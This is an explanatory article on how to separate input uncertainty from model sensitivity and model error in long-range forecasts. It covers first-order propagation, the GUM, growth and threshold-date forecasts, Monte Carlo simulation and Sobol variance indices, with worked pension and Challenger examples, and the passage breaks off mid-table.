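# Separating input uncertainty from model sensitivity in long-range forecasts

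## Why a long-range forecast is uncertain

A long-range forecast is an estimate of some quantity decades ahead: what a state pension will cost in 2100, how much debt a government will carry in 2055, the price of oil in thirty years. Forecasters seldom guess such a figure directly. They pick out the things that drive it, choose values for them, and calculate the figure from those values. The usual name for a calculation of this kind is a projection, and it has the form

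outcome = f(inputs)

where f stands for the equations, or the computer program, that turn the inputs into the outcome. A projection can miss because the forecaster put in poor numbers, because f magnified a small error in good ones, or because f was wrong. The remedies differ, and a reader who sees only "500, plus or minus 10" has no way of telling which trouble lies behind the 10.

An *input* is a quantity that the forecaster feeds into the projection, such as a fertility rate or a rate of economic growth. *Input uncertainty* is the spread of values the input might take. Forecasters usually state it as a range or as a standard deviation, which is the square root of the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Variance is useful because the variances from independent sources add up. *Sensitivity*, or slope, is how much the outcome changes when an input changes by one unit.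 Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, write it in its simplest form as a derivative, dy/dx. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about the model f, meaning the form of its equations or the coefficients in them, so it includes doubt about whether the slope is right.

Forecasts tend to become more uncertain as the horizon lengthens. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years; at 3 per cent it is 4.4 times as large, a difference of 63 per cent. Over ten years, the same one-point error in the growth rate makes a difference of only about 10 per cent. The forecast's sensitivity to the growth rate therefore rises with the horizon. The input also has more time to change, and equations fitted to past data have to hold in conditions that nobody has yet observed.

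### Two forecasts with the same range

Suppose two cities are each forecasting what they will spend on retired people in 2056. The first pays pensions to its former employees, which cost 10 million a year per thousand pensioners. It has good staff records, and its forecaster expects 50 thousand pensioners, give or take 1 thousand. The second gives every retired resident a bus pass and a small heating allowance, which together cost 1 million a year per thousand people. It keeps no register of residents, and its forecaster can predict the number of retired residents in 2056 only to within 10 thousand.

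The first forecast has a slope of 10 and an input spread of 1, while the second has a slope of 1 and an input spread of 10. Multiplying the slope by the spread gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 10 million for both.

More counting will not help the first city much, since the staff records already hold most of what anyone can know. It would do better to make its budget less sensitive to the number of pensioners. For instance, it could trim all pensions a little when there are more pensioners than expected, so that an extra thousand adds 4 million instead of 10 million. The range would then shrink to plus or minus 4 million, with the pensioners carrying the rest of the risk. In the second city the slope is already low, and the council would have to withdraw most of the allowance to get the same improvement by lowering it further. That city needs better data. A proper count of residents by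 age that narrowed the number to within 4 thousand would also bring its range to plus or minus 4 million.

Halving either factor halves the range in either city, so these choices depend on which factor someone can actually change, and at what price. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, separate uncertainty from imperfect knowledge, which research may reduce, from uncertainty due to real variability in people, nature or technology, which research may leave unchanged. If the second city's 10 thousand came from unforeseeable migration rather than a missing register, a survey would waste money. For such cases, Walker and colleagues recommend robust plans, which work in many situations, or adaptive ones, which are easy to change. They also warn that research sometimes widens a range by uncovering unsuspected complications.

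Slopes can be compared directly only when the inputs are in the same units. If the first city had counted its pensioners in hundreds, its slope would have been 1 and its input spread 10, the same figures as the second city's. The contrast between the cities holds because both forecasters count in thousands of people. When the inputs are of different kinds, such as an interest rate and a birth rate, a slope means little without the range over which its input might plausibly move. The inputs to worry about most are those with both a large spread and a large slope, as *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) points out for energy systems.

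### Doubt about the model

Once f is written down, anyone can calculate its slope exactly. In the first city, f is "cost = 10 × thousands of pensioners", so the slope is 10 regardless of what happens in 2056. If f is curved, the slope varies with the input but is still exact at each point (for outcome = x², it is 6 at x = 3 and 10 at x = 5). A large computer model may have no formula to differentiate, in which case the modeller can change an input slightly, run the program again and see how much the output changes.

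The equation f may also be wrong. Suppose the council raises pensions faster than the forecaster assumed, so that in 2056 a thousand pensioners cost 12 million. With 50 thousand pensioners, the bill is 600 million instead of 500 million, and the error is ten times the stated range. Neither a perfect count of pensioners nor a more careful calculation of the slope would have prevented this error, because the slope was already exact for the wrong equation. The forecaster got "plus or minus 10" by multiplying a slope by a spread, assuming f was right, so that figure leaves out doubt about f, which must be added as a third source of uncertainty.

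Kennedy and O'Hagan, two statisticians whose method *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) reviews, gave this third source a term of its own. In their scheme an observation is

y = m(x, θ) + δ + ε

where m is the computer model, x the inputs, θ the model's adjustable coefficients, δ the error of the model itself and ε random noise, such as errors of measurement. With enough observations a statistician can estimate δ. For an outcome forty years away there are no observations, and δ has to come from judgement or from the record of similar models.

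Almost all the doubt about the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986 was of this kind. The night before, the engineers had a forecast of 31°F, so the input was hardly in question. They also had records of damage to the rubber seals, or O-rings, on 23 earlier flights, none of them colder than 53°F. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted six different equations to those records. In five of them the damage depended on temperature, and their curves were nearly identical over the range of past flights. At 31°F, however, their average probabilities of seal erosion in a joint ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. When Draper combined the six, weighting each by how well the data supported it, the variance was more than twice what he got from the single equation that earlier analysts had chosen. About 30 per cent of it came from the choice of equation, and the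 rest from coefficients that could not be estimated precisely from 23 flights. The practical conclusion did not change, since the launch was too dangerous under every sensible version. But a long-range forecast is also an extrapolation, and a good fit to the past is weak evidence about which equation to extend.

Draper's other example is a long-range forecast of the world oil price from 1981 to 2020. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to make the forecast. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and growth rates, and their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the equally weighted average of the ten models' forecasts for 1986 was about $39 a barrel. The differences between the models implied a 90 per cent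 range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

That range reflected only the disagreement between models given one set of inputs. It left out the uncertainty of the inputs, although one of the eleven other scenarios had been fairly close to what happened, and the error to be expected from any single model even with the right inputs. Draper included both, and estimated that scenarios accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance, differences between models for another 40, and the error within individual models for 20. A price of $13 still looked unlikely, about one eighteenth as likely as the most probable price of $37, but it was no longer out of the question. Draper chose this case knowing the outcome, so it cannot show how often forecasters make this mistake, but it does show that they could have calculated the fuller range in 1980. According to an estimate he cites, governments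 and companies invested about $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

### Where the model ends

The modeller decides what counts as an input. Walker and colleagues describe a model as a system with a boundary, and inputs are whatever crosses it. In the first city's model, the number of pensioners is an input. A bigger model could calculate that number from hiring, retirement ages and death rates, which would then be the inputs. Some of the input uncertainty would become model uncertainty, because it would now be doubt about the equation linking hiring to retirement. Nothing about 2056 would be any more or less certain. So a claim that most of the uncertainty in a forecast "comes from the inputs" is hard to interpret without knowing where its author drew the boundary.

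Extending the model's boundary to include nearly everything has a drawback, because every new equation brings coefficients that someone must estimate from data. Walker and colleagues observe that a simple model tends to err because of its structure, while a complicated one can fit the past very well and still err because the data cannot determine all its coefficients. Past some point, added detail makes the outcome less certain. Walker and colleagues list coefficients separately from model structure, and so does *Uncertainty location*, part of the guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. Since coefficients belong to f, it is simpler to count uncertainty about them as model uncertainty too.

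The boundary between inputs and model can also split a feedback loop. If generous pensions attract staff who later draw them, the cost in 2056 depends on the number of pensioners, which in turn depends on what the city pays. This difficulty is acute in forecasts of AI progress, because AI systems may speed up the research that improves them.

### Asking how wide, and asking why

An *uncertainty analysis* estimates how wide the range of outcomes is. The analyst runs the model many times with different plausible input values and looks at the spread of the results. A *sensitivity analysis* divides that spread among the inputs, to show, for example, that one input is responsible for 70 per cent of the variation. Saltelli and colleagues recommend doing the uncertainty analysis first, because analysts can't divide up an uncertainty before they have estimated it.

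The term "sensitivity analysis" can be misleading. Saltelli and colleagues note that economists often use it for a test of how far a result holds up under other assumptions, which is closer to an uncertainty analysis. They suspect that the econometrician Edward Leamer's paper "Sensitivity analysis would help" influenced this usage. The term also covers both local and global methods. A local method finds the slope at one chosen point and needs no information about how far the inputs might vary. Global methods, the subject of Francom and Nachtsheim's *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), cover the whole region in which the inputs might lie, so the analyst has to specify that region beforehand.

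A global analysis therefore combines slope and spread. In both cities it would correctly attribute all of the variation to the number of retired people, but that result would not help the council choose between a new pension rule and a new survey, because the choice requires separate figures for the slope and the input range.

### What the separation is good for

Separating input uncertainty from model sensitivity is most directly useful for deciding what to measure. Saltelli and colleagues use "factor prioritisation" to mean finding the inputs that contribute most to the spread, so that researchers can study them first, and "factor fixing" to mean finding those that contribute so little that the modeller can set them to a single value. *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) reports that ecologists also use the results to set research priorities. Walker and colleagues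 suggest comparing the sources of uncertainty at the start of a project and including the model among them, because improving an equation is sometimes a better use of resources than improving the data.

The separation also helps to show where forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster expects 50 thousand pensioners at 10 million per thousand, a bill of 500 million, and a rival expects 52 thousand at 12 million, a bill of 624 million. Putting the rival's 52 thousand into the first forecaster's equation gives 520 million, so the number of pensioners explains 20 million of the 124 million gap and the cost per head explains 104 million. (Changing the cost per head first makes the split 24 million and 100 million, because the two differences multiply each other.) Arguing about population trends would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. The Energy Modeling Forum did much the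 same on a larger scale when it gave ten models identical scenarios, so that any remaining differences had to come from the models.

A reader who knows the slope can check whether a stated range is too narrow by dividing the range by the slope, which gives the input error it implies. If the first city publishes a range of plus or minus 10 million with a slope of 10, it is claiming to know the number of pensioners three decades ahead to within 1 thousand. If its forecasts of thirty years ago missed today's number by 3 thousand, a range of plus or minus 30 million would be easier to believe, even before any allowance for a wrong equation. The check works only where forecasters publish their slopes and input ranges. The AQuA Book, the British government's guidance on the quality of analysis, aims to promote transparency about assumptions and uncertainty, according to the Government Actuary's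 Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025).

Ranges also come out too narrow because many analysts vary one input at a time and hold the rest at their central values, so they never see what happens when several inputs differ from those values at once. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that, with ten inputs, this leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of 131 articles on valuing investments that a firm can delay or abandon, found that most still either varied one input at a time or did no sensitivity analysis at all.

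Saltelli and colleagues, following Leamer, think that some modellers deliberately narrow, or "massage", their input ranges until the answer looks respectable. They may do this because an honest calculation can show that a project is as likely to bring large losses as large gains, which its sponsor does not want to hear. The check that Saltelli and colleagues propose also covers suspiciously wide ranges, because a party that wants to prevent a decision can gain from exaggerating the uncertainty.

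## Multiplying slopes by spreads

The two cities each had one uncertain input, so a single multiplication gave the range. Most projections have several. Adding their separate ranges would usually overstate the total range, because errors in independent inputs seldom all push the forecast in the same direction.

### The first-order rule

Suppose the outcome y depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and that its slopes at their central values are c₁ and c₂. If the inputs miss by d₁ and d₂, and f is nearly straight over those distances, then y misses by about c₁d₁ + c₂d₂. The square of that miss is

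c₁²d₁² + c₂²d₂² + 2c₁c₂d₁d₂

To get the variance, average each term. The average of d₁² is the variance of x₁. The average of d₁d₂ is the *covariance* of the two inputs, which is positive when they tend to be too high together or too low together. The result is

Var(y) ≈ c₁² Var(x₁) + c₂² Var(x₂) + 2c₁c₂ Cov(x₁, x₂)

Each additional input adds its squared slope times its variance, and each additional pair of inputs adds a covariance term, which is zero if the two are independent. Statisticians call this formula the delta method, or the first-order rule, because it uses only first derivatives.

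Calibration laboratories use the same rule to work out how far to trust a reading. Their reference is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), usually called the GUM after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. In one of its examples, a voltage has two independent sources of uncertainty, of 12 and 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is 15 microvolts, not their sum of 20.7, because the rule adds the squares and takes the square root. Squaring also means that the larger source accounts for about two thirds of the variance, so narrowing a small source hardly changes the total.

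If the model is a computer program, the GUM describes a way to calculate slope times spread in one step. The analyst runs the program with an input one standard deviation above its central value, then one standard deviation below, and halves the difference between the two outputs.

JCGM accepts spreads based on either repeated observations or judgement. Experts usually give their judgement as a range, and the forecaster has to know what probability that range covers. For a bell-shaped distribution, the standard deviation is the half-width of a 95 per cent range divided by 1.96, or the half-width of a 50 per cent range multiplied by 1.48. Mistaking a 50 per cent range for a 95 per cent range makes the standard deviation almost three times too small and the variance more than eight times too small. JCGM also warns against counting the same uncertainty twice, as a forecaster would by measuring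 the past spread of economic growth, recessions included, and then adding a separate allowance for recessions.

Leaving out the covariances can distort the result as much. In another of the GUM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values by the same amount, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent gives 0.32 ohm. A forecaster who adds up fifty regional projections based on one national growth rate will likewise understate the uncertainty of the total if they treat the regional errors as independent.

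Covariance can also narrow a range. Suppose a pension scheme's income and cost each have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.8 because inflation raises both. The balance is income minus cost, so the slopes are 1 and −1, and the variance of the balance is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. Its standard deviation is 6.3, compared with 14.1 if the inputs were independent.

### Percentages and logarithms

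Slopes depend on units, but an *elasticity* does not: it is the percentage change in the outcome when an input changes by 1 per cent. In a model that multiplies its inputs,

y = c · x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂

the elasticities are simply the exponents p₁ and p₂. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln y = ln c + p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂

This relationship is linear in the logarithms, so the first-order rule is exact for them, however wide the ranges. The forecaster only has to state each spread as a factor ("within a factor of two") instead of an amount. If y is the product of three independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of a factor of two, then y has a standard deviation of a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, rather than the 8 given by multiplying the three factors together.

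Logarithms also suit growth, because they turn multiplication into addition. A quantity that grows at a rate g for T years is multiplied by e^(gT), so its logarithm rises by gT.

### When the slope is uncertain too

So far the slopes have been fixed numbers. When a slope is itself in doubt, the same arithmetic can handle the simplest case. Let y = βx, where the slope β and the input x are independent, with means β̄ and x̄ and standard deviations σβ and σx. The variance of y is the average of β²x² minus the square of the average of βx. Independence lets each average split into a product:

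Var(y) = (β̄² + σβ²)(x̄² + σx²) − β̄²x̄²

Multiplying out leaves three terms:

Var(y) = β̄²σx² + x̄²σβ² + σβ²σx²

The *input part*, β̄²σx², is the variance that would remain if the slope were certain. The *sensitivity part*, x̄²σβ², is the variance that would remain if the input were certain. The *joint part*, σβ²σx², is nonzero only when both are uncertain.

In the first city, x is 50 thousand pensioners, give or take 1 thousand, and β is 10 million per thousand. If the council's future pension awards leave β uncertain by 1 million, the input part is 10² × 1² = 100, the sensitivity part is 50² × 1² = 2,500, and the joint part is 1. The total is 2,601, and its square root is 51. The city's range is therefore plus or minus 51 million, about five times what it published, and 96 per cent of the variance comes from the cost per head. Knowing the exact number of future pensioners would reduce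 the range only to 50 million, while a binding pension rule that fixed the cost per head would reduce it to 10 million.

The first-order rule, applied to βx, gives the input and sensitivity parts but omits the joint part. Goodman, who derived the exact formula, pointed out that the approximation is therefore always too low, by an amount that depends on the relative spreads. In the city the shortfall is 1 part in 2,600. If the slope and the input were each uncertain by half their own value, it would be one eighth, which is too large to ignore. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969) showed in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* that the formula does not require full independence. The derivation above uses independence only to split the averages of βx and β²x².

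The sensitivity part contains x̄ because the line y = βx passes through zero, so doubt about its slope has the whole distance from zero to x̄ over which to build up. Forecasters more often start from a known point, x₀, and project from there:

y = y₀ + β(x − x₀)

The sensitivity part is then (x̄ − x₀)²σβ², so an uncertain slope adds little uncertainty close to the known point but more farther away. The engineers who had to judge the Challenger launch were 22°F from their coldest earlier flight, and a forecaster may be 75 years from the latest data.

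### How the horizon changes the split

Time is an input that everyone knows exactly, which makes growth a convenient case. Let Y be a quantity such as national income, and suppose its growth in each year is a constant mean rate g plus a random shock. After T years,

ln Y_T = ln Y₀ + gT + (the sum of T yearly shocks)

The shocks are independent, with a standard deviation of σ each, so their variances add up to σ²T. This is *process variance*, and it would be there even if the forecaster knew g perfectly. But g is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of τ. It acts as a slope on T, so its contribution is a sensitivity part, τ²T². This is *parameter uncertainty*. The total is

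Var(ln Y_T) = σ²T + τ²T²

Shocks partly cancel out over the years, but a wrong mean adds the same error every year. The table uses σ = 2 percentage points and τ = 0.5 percentage points.

| Horizon (years) | Yearly shocks, σ²T | Unknown mean, τ²T² | Share from unknown mean | Standard deviation of ln Y (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 6% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 38% | 8.1 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 50% | 11.3 |
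| 30 | 120 | 225 | 65% | 18.6 |
| 75 | 300 | 1,406 | 82% | 41.3 |

The shocks and the uncertain mean contribute equally when T = σ²/τ², which here is 16 years. A forecaster who simulated the shocks but treated the mean as certain would understate the spread only slightly at one year, but at 75 years would report a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 41. The best way to reduce the spread also depends on the horizon. At 75 years, halving τ reduces the standard deviation from 41 points to about 26, while eliminating the shocks reduces it only to 37.5.

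If the forecaster estimates the mean from m past years of independent shocks, then τ² = σ²/m, and the variance becomes σ²(T + T²/m). The two contributions are equal when T = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. The 0.5 points in the table is what 16 years of data would give.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. They credit Sampson (1991) with splitting the error into accumulated shocks and a misjudged mean. They forecast costs using only the data available at past dates, then compared the errors with those the formula predicted. The formula worked surprisingly well given that many records covered only 15 or 20 years. It worked better when they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other, which makes errors larger because less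 cancels out. Yearly shocks should contribute most of the error until the forecast reaches about as far ahead as the record goes back, after which the misjudged mean contributes more. That point is about 38 years ahead for transistors and nine for isopropyl alcohol.

The test somewhat favors the method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling over the full record, but someone forecasting a young technology doesn't yet know whether its costs will clearly fall. The formula also assumes a constant mean, and Farmer and Lafond note that errors can grow faster than T² if the mean drifts.

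### Forecasting a date

Often the question is when something will happen: when debt will pass a limit, when solar power will cost less than coal, or when an AI system will be able to do a certain job. If a quantity starts at Y₀ and grows steadily at a rate g, it reaches a threshold K when Y₀e^(gT) = K. Solving for T gives

T* = ln(K/Y₀) / g

The numerator is the distance left to cover, measured in natural logarithms, and g is the speed. A tenfold rise is a distance of 2.3, so it takes 23 years at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

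Differentiating T* with respect to g gives a slope of −T*/g. At 10 per cent growth, an extra percentage point brings the date forward by about 2.3 years. At 5 per cent, the wait is 46 years and the slope is 9.2 years per point. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate when growth is slow. But the elasticity is always −1, so growth that is 1 per cent faster (10.1 per cent instead of 10) shortens the wait by about 1 per cent.

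Because the slope steepens as g falls, symmetric uncertainty about g produces an asymmetric spread of dates. Suppose g is 10 per cent, give or take 3 points. At 13 per cent the threshold is 17.7 years away, about 5 years sooner than the central estimate of 23 years. At 7 per cent it is 32.9 years away, about 10 years later than the central estimate. The first-order rule would give plus or minus 7 years, which is too wide on the early side and too narrow on the late side. The median date is still 23 years away, because any growth rate above the median rate gives a date earlier than the median date.

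An uncertainty of three points in a rate of ten is plausible. Farmer and Lafond found that, among 53 technologies, those that improve faster also fluctuate more. On their fitted line, a technology whose costs fall by 10 points a year has yearly shocks of almost 10 points. Sixteen years of such data would leave the mean rate uncertain by about 2.4 points, or roughly a quarter of its value.

Logarithms tidy up the asymmetry. Writing D for the distance ln(K/Y₀),

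ln T* = ln D − ln g

and if distance and speed are independent,

Var(ln T*) = Var(ln D) + Var(ln g)

This calculation is exact and has no joint part. If ln D has a standard deviation of 0.2 and ln g has one of 0.3, the total variance is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and speed (g) accounts for 69 per cent of it. The standard deviation is 0.36, or a factor of 1.43, so a central estimate of 23 years has a range of 16 to 33 years.

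Whether doubt about the threshold or about the growth rate matters more depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose the forecaster knows the threshold only to within a factor of two. At 10 per cent growth, that factor shifts the date by 6.9 years wherever the threshold lies. For a tenfold rise, this is 30 per cent of the wait, so it matters about as much as a 30 per cent doubt about the growth rate. For a thousandfold rise, which takes 69 years, it is only 10 per cent of the wait, and the same doubt about the growth rate accounts for about 90 per cent of the variance. Two people who disagree about a distant date should therefore usually discuss the growth rate first. If the threshold is close, they may do better to agree on what would count as reaching it.

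Yearly shocks also move the date, by a standard deviation of about σ√T*/g. With shocks of 2 percentage points and growth of 10 per cent, that is slightly under one year on a 23-year forecast, which is small compared with the effect of uncertainty about g. The assumption that distance and speed are independent is a bigger concern. If a forecaster uses one noisy series to estimate both today's level and its growth, an unusually high last observation makes the distance look shorter and the speed look faster, and both errors make the forecast date earlier.

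### Where the rule fails

The first-order rule replaces a curve with its tangent, so it is reliable only for inputs close to the point where the two touch. For the economy that grows to 2.7 times its size in 50 years, at 2 per cent a year, the slope is 1.3 per percentage point of growth. For an input range of plus or minus 1 point, the rule gives 1.4 to 4.0, against a true range of 1.6 to 4.4, which is tolerable. For plus or minus 3 points, it gives −1.3 to 6.7, against a true range of 0.6 to 11.5, and the lower estimate is impossible because an economy cannot have a negative size. Working in logarithms would have prevented this, but not every curve is exponential.

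Curvature also shifts the central estimate. Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, gives the example of a vertical height measured with an instrument that may be leaning slightly. If the instrument reads l and leans at an angle b, the true height is l cos b. The best guess for b is zero, where the slope of the cosine is also zero, so the lean adds no uncertainty by the first-order rule. Yet a lean in either direction makes the reading too high. If b has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the true height is on average 0.5 per cent below the reading.

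The GUM's main text corrected the spread for strongly curved models but not the estimate, an omission that had gone unnoticed until recently, according to the January 2025 minutes (JCGM, *27th Meeting*, 2025). A draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), includes the missing correction. For independent, normally distributed inputs, the correction adds to the estimate half the second derivative times the variance, summed over the inputs. One delegate worried that 10,000 calibration laboratories might have to redo their calculations. Bich, who leads the working group on the GUM, replied that routine calibrations rarely need such terms. The amendment went out for its final circulation in December 2025 (JCGM, *28th Meeting*, 2026).

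Bich's reassurance holds for instruments whose errors are a tiny fraction of the reading, but errors in long-range forecasts are seldom that small. For a threshold date, the correction is T*(τ/g)². With growth of 10 per cent, plus or minus 3 points, it moves the mean date from 23 years to about 25 and leaves the median unchanged.

Thresholds inside a model cause worse problems, because the slope near a jump doesn't reveal the jump. Suppose a town has a flood wall 5 metres high, and expects the highest flood of the century to reach 4 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The flood costs 100 million if it tops the wall and nothing otherwise. At 4 metres the slope is zero, since a few extra centimetres of water do no damage, so the first-order rule gives an uncertainty of zero. But if the flood height follows a bell curve, there is a 16 per cent chance that the water will top the wall,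 and the standard deviation of the cost is about 37 million.

The usual remedy is simulation. JCGM (2008), in a supplement to the GUM, describes the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs the model many times with input values drawn at random from their distributions. JCGM recommends it when a straight line approximates the model poorly, when the outcome's distribution is lopsided, or when the uncertainty is about as large as the estimate. All three conditions are common in long-range forecasts. The supplement also includes a procedure for checking whether the simpler rule is accurate enough.

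A simulation needs a whole distribution for each input, while the first-order rule needs only a standard deviation, and the result can depend on parts of that distribution that nobody considered carefully. If g follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points, there is a 2 per cent chance that growth is zero or negative and the threshold is never reached. Some positive draws are so close to zero that the date is thousands of years away. The average date then has no stable value, however many runs there are, so the forecaster should report the median, a range of percentiles and the chance that the date never comes.

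## Splitting variance when inputs interact or move together

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how wide the range of outcomes is, but not which inputs made it wide. Under the first-order rule, each independent input had its own term, so analysts could read its share of the variance directly. A curved model has no such terms, so analysts instead ask how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if they learned the true value of one input.

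### What one input explains

Take Y = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They could be the number of pensioners and the cost per pensioner, each measured relative to its central estimate. The exact formula for a product gives Y a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.5625.

Suppose we learn that X₁ equals x. The best forecast of Y becomes x, and the remaining variance is 0.25x². If x is 1, the remaining variance is 0.25, less than half of what it was. If x is 2, the remaining variance is 1, so we are less certain about Y than before. We don't know x in advance, so we average over its possible values. The average of x² is 1.25, so the average remaining variance is 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125.

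The *law of total variance* links this remainder to the part that disappears:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E(Var[Y | Xᵢ])

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the mean of Y once Xᵢ is known. The last term is the average remaining variance, and the first term on the right is the variance that Xᵢ explains. Dividing the explained part by the total gives the *first-order index*:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The index for X₁ is 0.25/0.5625, or 0.44, and by symmetry X₂ has the same index. The two indices add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 of the variance that neither input explains alone.

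To find the rest, write the model as a sum of pieces, an idea that goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding and that the mathematician Ilya Sobol' applied to computer models:

f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the mean of Y. Each fᵢ is the amount by which knowing Xᵢ moves the forecast away from that mean, and each fᵢⱼ is the further amount by which knowing a pair moves it, beyond the two separate movements. For the product, the pieces are

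X₁X₂ = 1 + (X₁ − 1) + (X₂ − 1) + (X₁ − 1)(X₂ − 1)

When the inputs are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance, which here is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.5625. The last piece is the *interaction*, and its share is 0.0625/0.5625 = 0.11. It is the joint part in the earlier formula for an uncertain slope times an uncertain input.

A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 such pieces. With ten inputs there are 1,023, including 45 for pairs alone, as Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, a paper on a software package for these calculations, point out. Analysts therefore seldom compute them all. They use the *total-effect index*, which adds an input's first-order share to every interaction that involves it:

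Tᵢ = E(Var[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

In the example T₁ = T₂ = 0.44 + 0.11 = 0.56. The two add up to 1.11, because both include the interaction.

Modellers use the first-order index to choose which input to study first, and the total-effect index to decide which inputs they can safely fix at a single value. They use the total-effect index for the second decision because an input with a first-order index of zero can still matter. Suppose a forecaster expects net migration to be zero and the average migrant to pay in as much as they draw out, and that both figures are uncertain and independent. The fiscal effect of migration is net migration multiplied by the net contribution per head. Learning either figure alone leaves the forecast at zero, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total-effect indices are 1 because all the variance comes from the interaction.

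Interaction also depends on the scale used to report the outcome. If X₁ and X₂ are always positive, the interaction of 0.11 disappears when the forecaster reports the logarithm of the outcome.

### Estimating the indices by swapping columns

Following the definitions literally would take two nested loops. An analyst would fix X₁ at one value, run the model a thousand times while the other inputs varied, and then repeat this for a thousand values of X₁. For ten inputs that means ten million runs. The usual method needs far fewer:

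1. Draw N random sets of values for all k inputs and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per input. Draw another N sets for a second matrix, B.
2. For each input, copy A and replace that input's column with the same column from B. This produces k hybrid matrices.
3. Run the model on every row of all k + 2 matrices, a total of N(k + 2) runs.
4. Compare the outputs row by row.

With N = 1,000 and ten inputs, this comes to 12,000 runs. For the product, one row of each matrix might look like this:

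| Matrix | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| A with X₁ from B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| A with X₂ from B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

The row from A and the row from the first hybrid differ only in X₁, so the difference of 0.30 between their outputs comes from X₁ alone. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, so squaring each difference, halving it and averaging over all N rows gives the variance that X₁ causes while the other inputs are held fixed. Dividing this variance by Var(Y) gives the total-effect index.

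The row from B and the row from the first hybrid have only X₁ in common. If their outputs tend to be high together or low together, X₁ must be the reason. The average of

f(B) × [f(hybrid) − f(A)]

measures that tendency, and dividing it by Var(Y) gives the first-order index. In the single row above the two quantities are 0.045 and −0.315, which mean nothing by themselves. Over many rows the averages settle at 0.3125 and 0.25, as they should.

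Several formulas turn runs like these into a total-effect index, and they are not equally good. Earlier comparisons mostly used a few standard test functions, and which formula did best depended on the choice of function. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas on thousands of artificial models with 3 to 100 inputs. They also drew the test conditions at random, including the number of runs, the shapes of the input distributions and the amount of interaction.

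Jansen's formula, described above, and Janon and Monod's did well in every respect, with Azzini and Rosati's close behind. The input rankings from these three typically had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ranking. Razavi and Gupta's formula ranked inputs equally well but overstated the indices when there were few runs. The other four typically had correlations between 0.2 and 0.35 and sometimes put the inputs in nearly the reverse order, partly because they produced impossible indices below 0 or above 1. Saltelli, who co-wrote the benchmark, had helped devise two of these four. The random models had no exact solutions, so the team estimated the "true" indices by applying Jansen's formula to a bigger sample, which may have biased the comparison slightly in its favor.

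Ranking inputs takes fewer runs than measuring their shares. In the benchmark, Jansen's formula reached a correlation of about 0.9 with 2 to 20 runs per input, and the correlation was almost perfect from 40 to 60. Stable values for the indices can take many more. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) gives the usual N as 100 to 10,000 or more, and cites a model with 30 inputs that needed over 130,000.

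*Global Sensitivity Analysis Using Sobol Indices* (Akash B V, 2026) used N = 32 for an ecosystem model of Californian cropland, which took 1,440 runs for each of 17 sites. The first-order indices added up to 1.93 on average, but the true sum cannot exceed 1 for independent inputs, so sampling error must have dominated many of them. Akash B V still considers the ranking reliable, and the benchmark gives some support for this in the case of total effects, since there were about 35 runs per input. That support does not extend to the sizes of the shares, including the finding that the model's own parameters account for about 71 per cent of the first-order variance.

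### Sensitivity and spread in one number

Now halve the standard deviation of X₁ in the product, from 0.5 to 0.25, and leave the function and X₂ as they were.

| | SD of X₁ = 0.5 | SD of X₁ = 0.25 |
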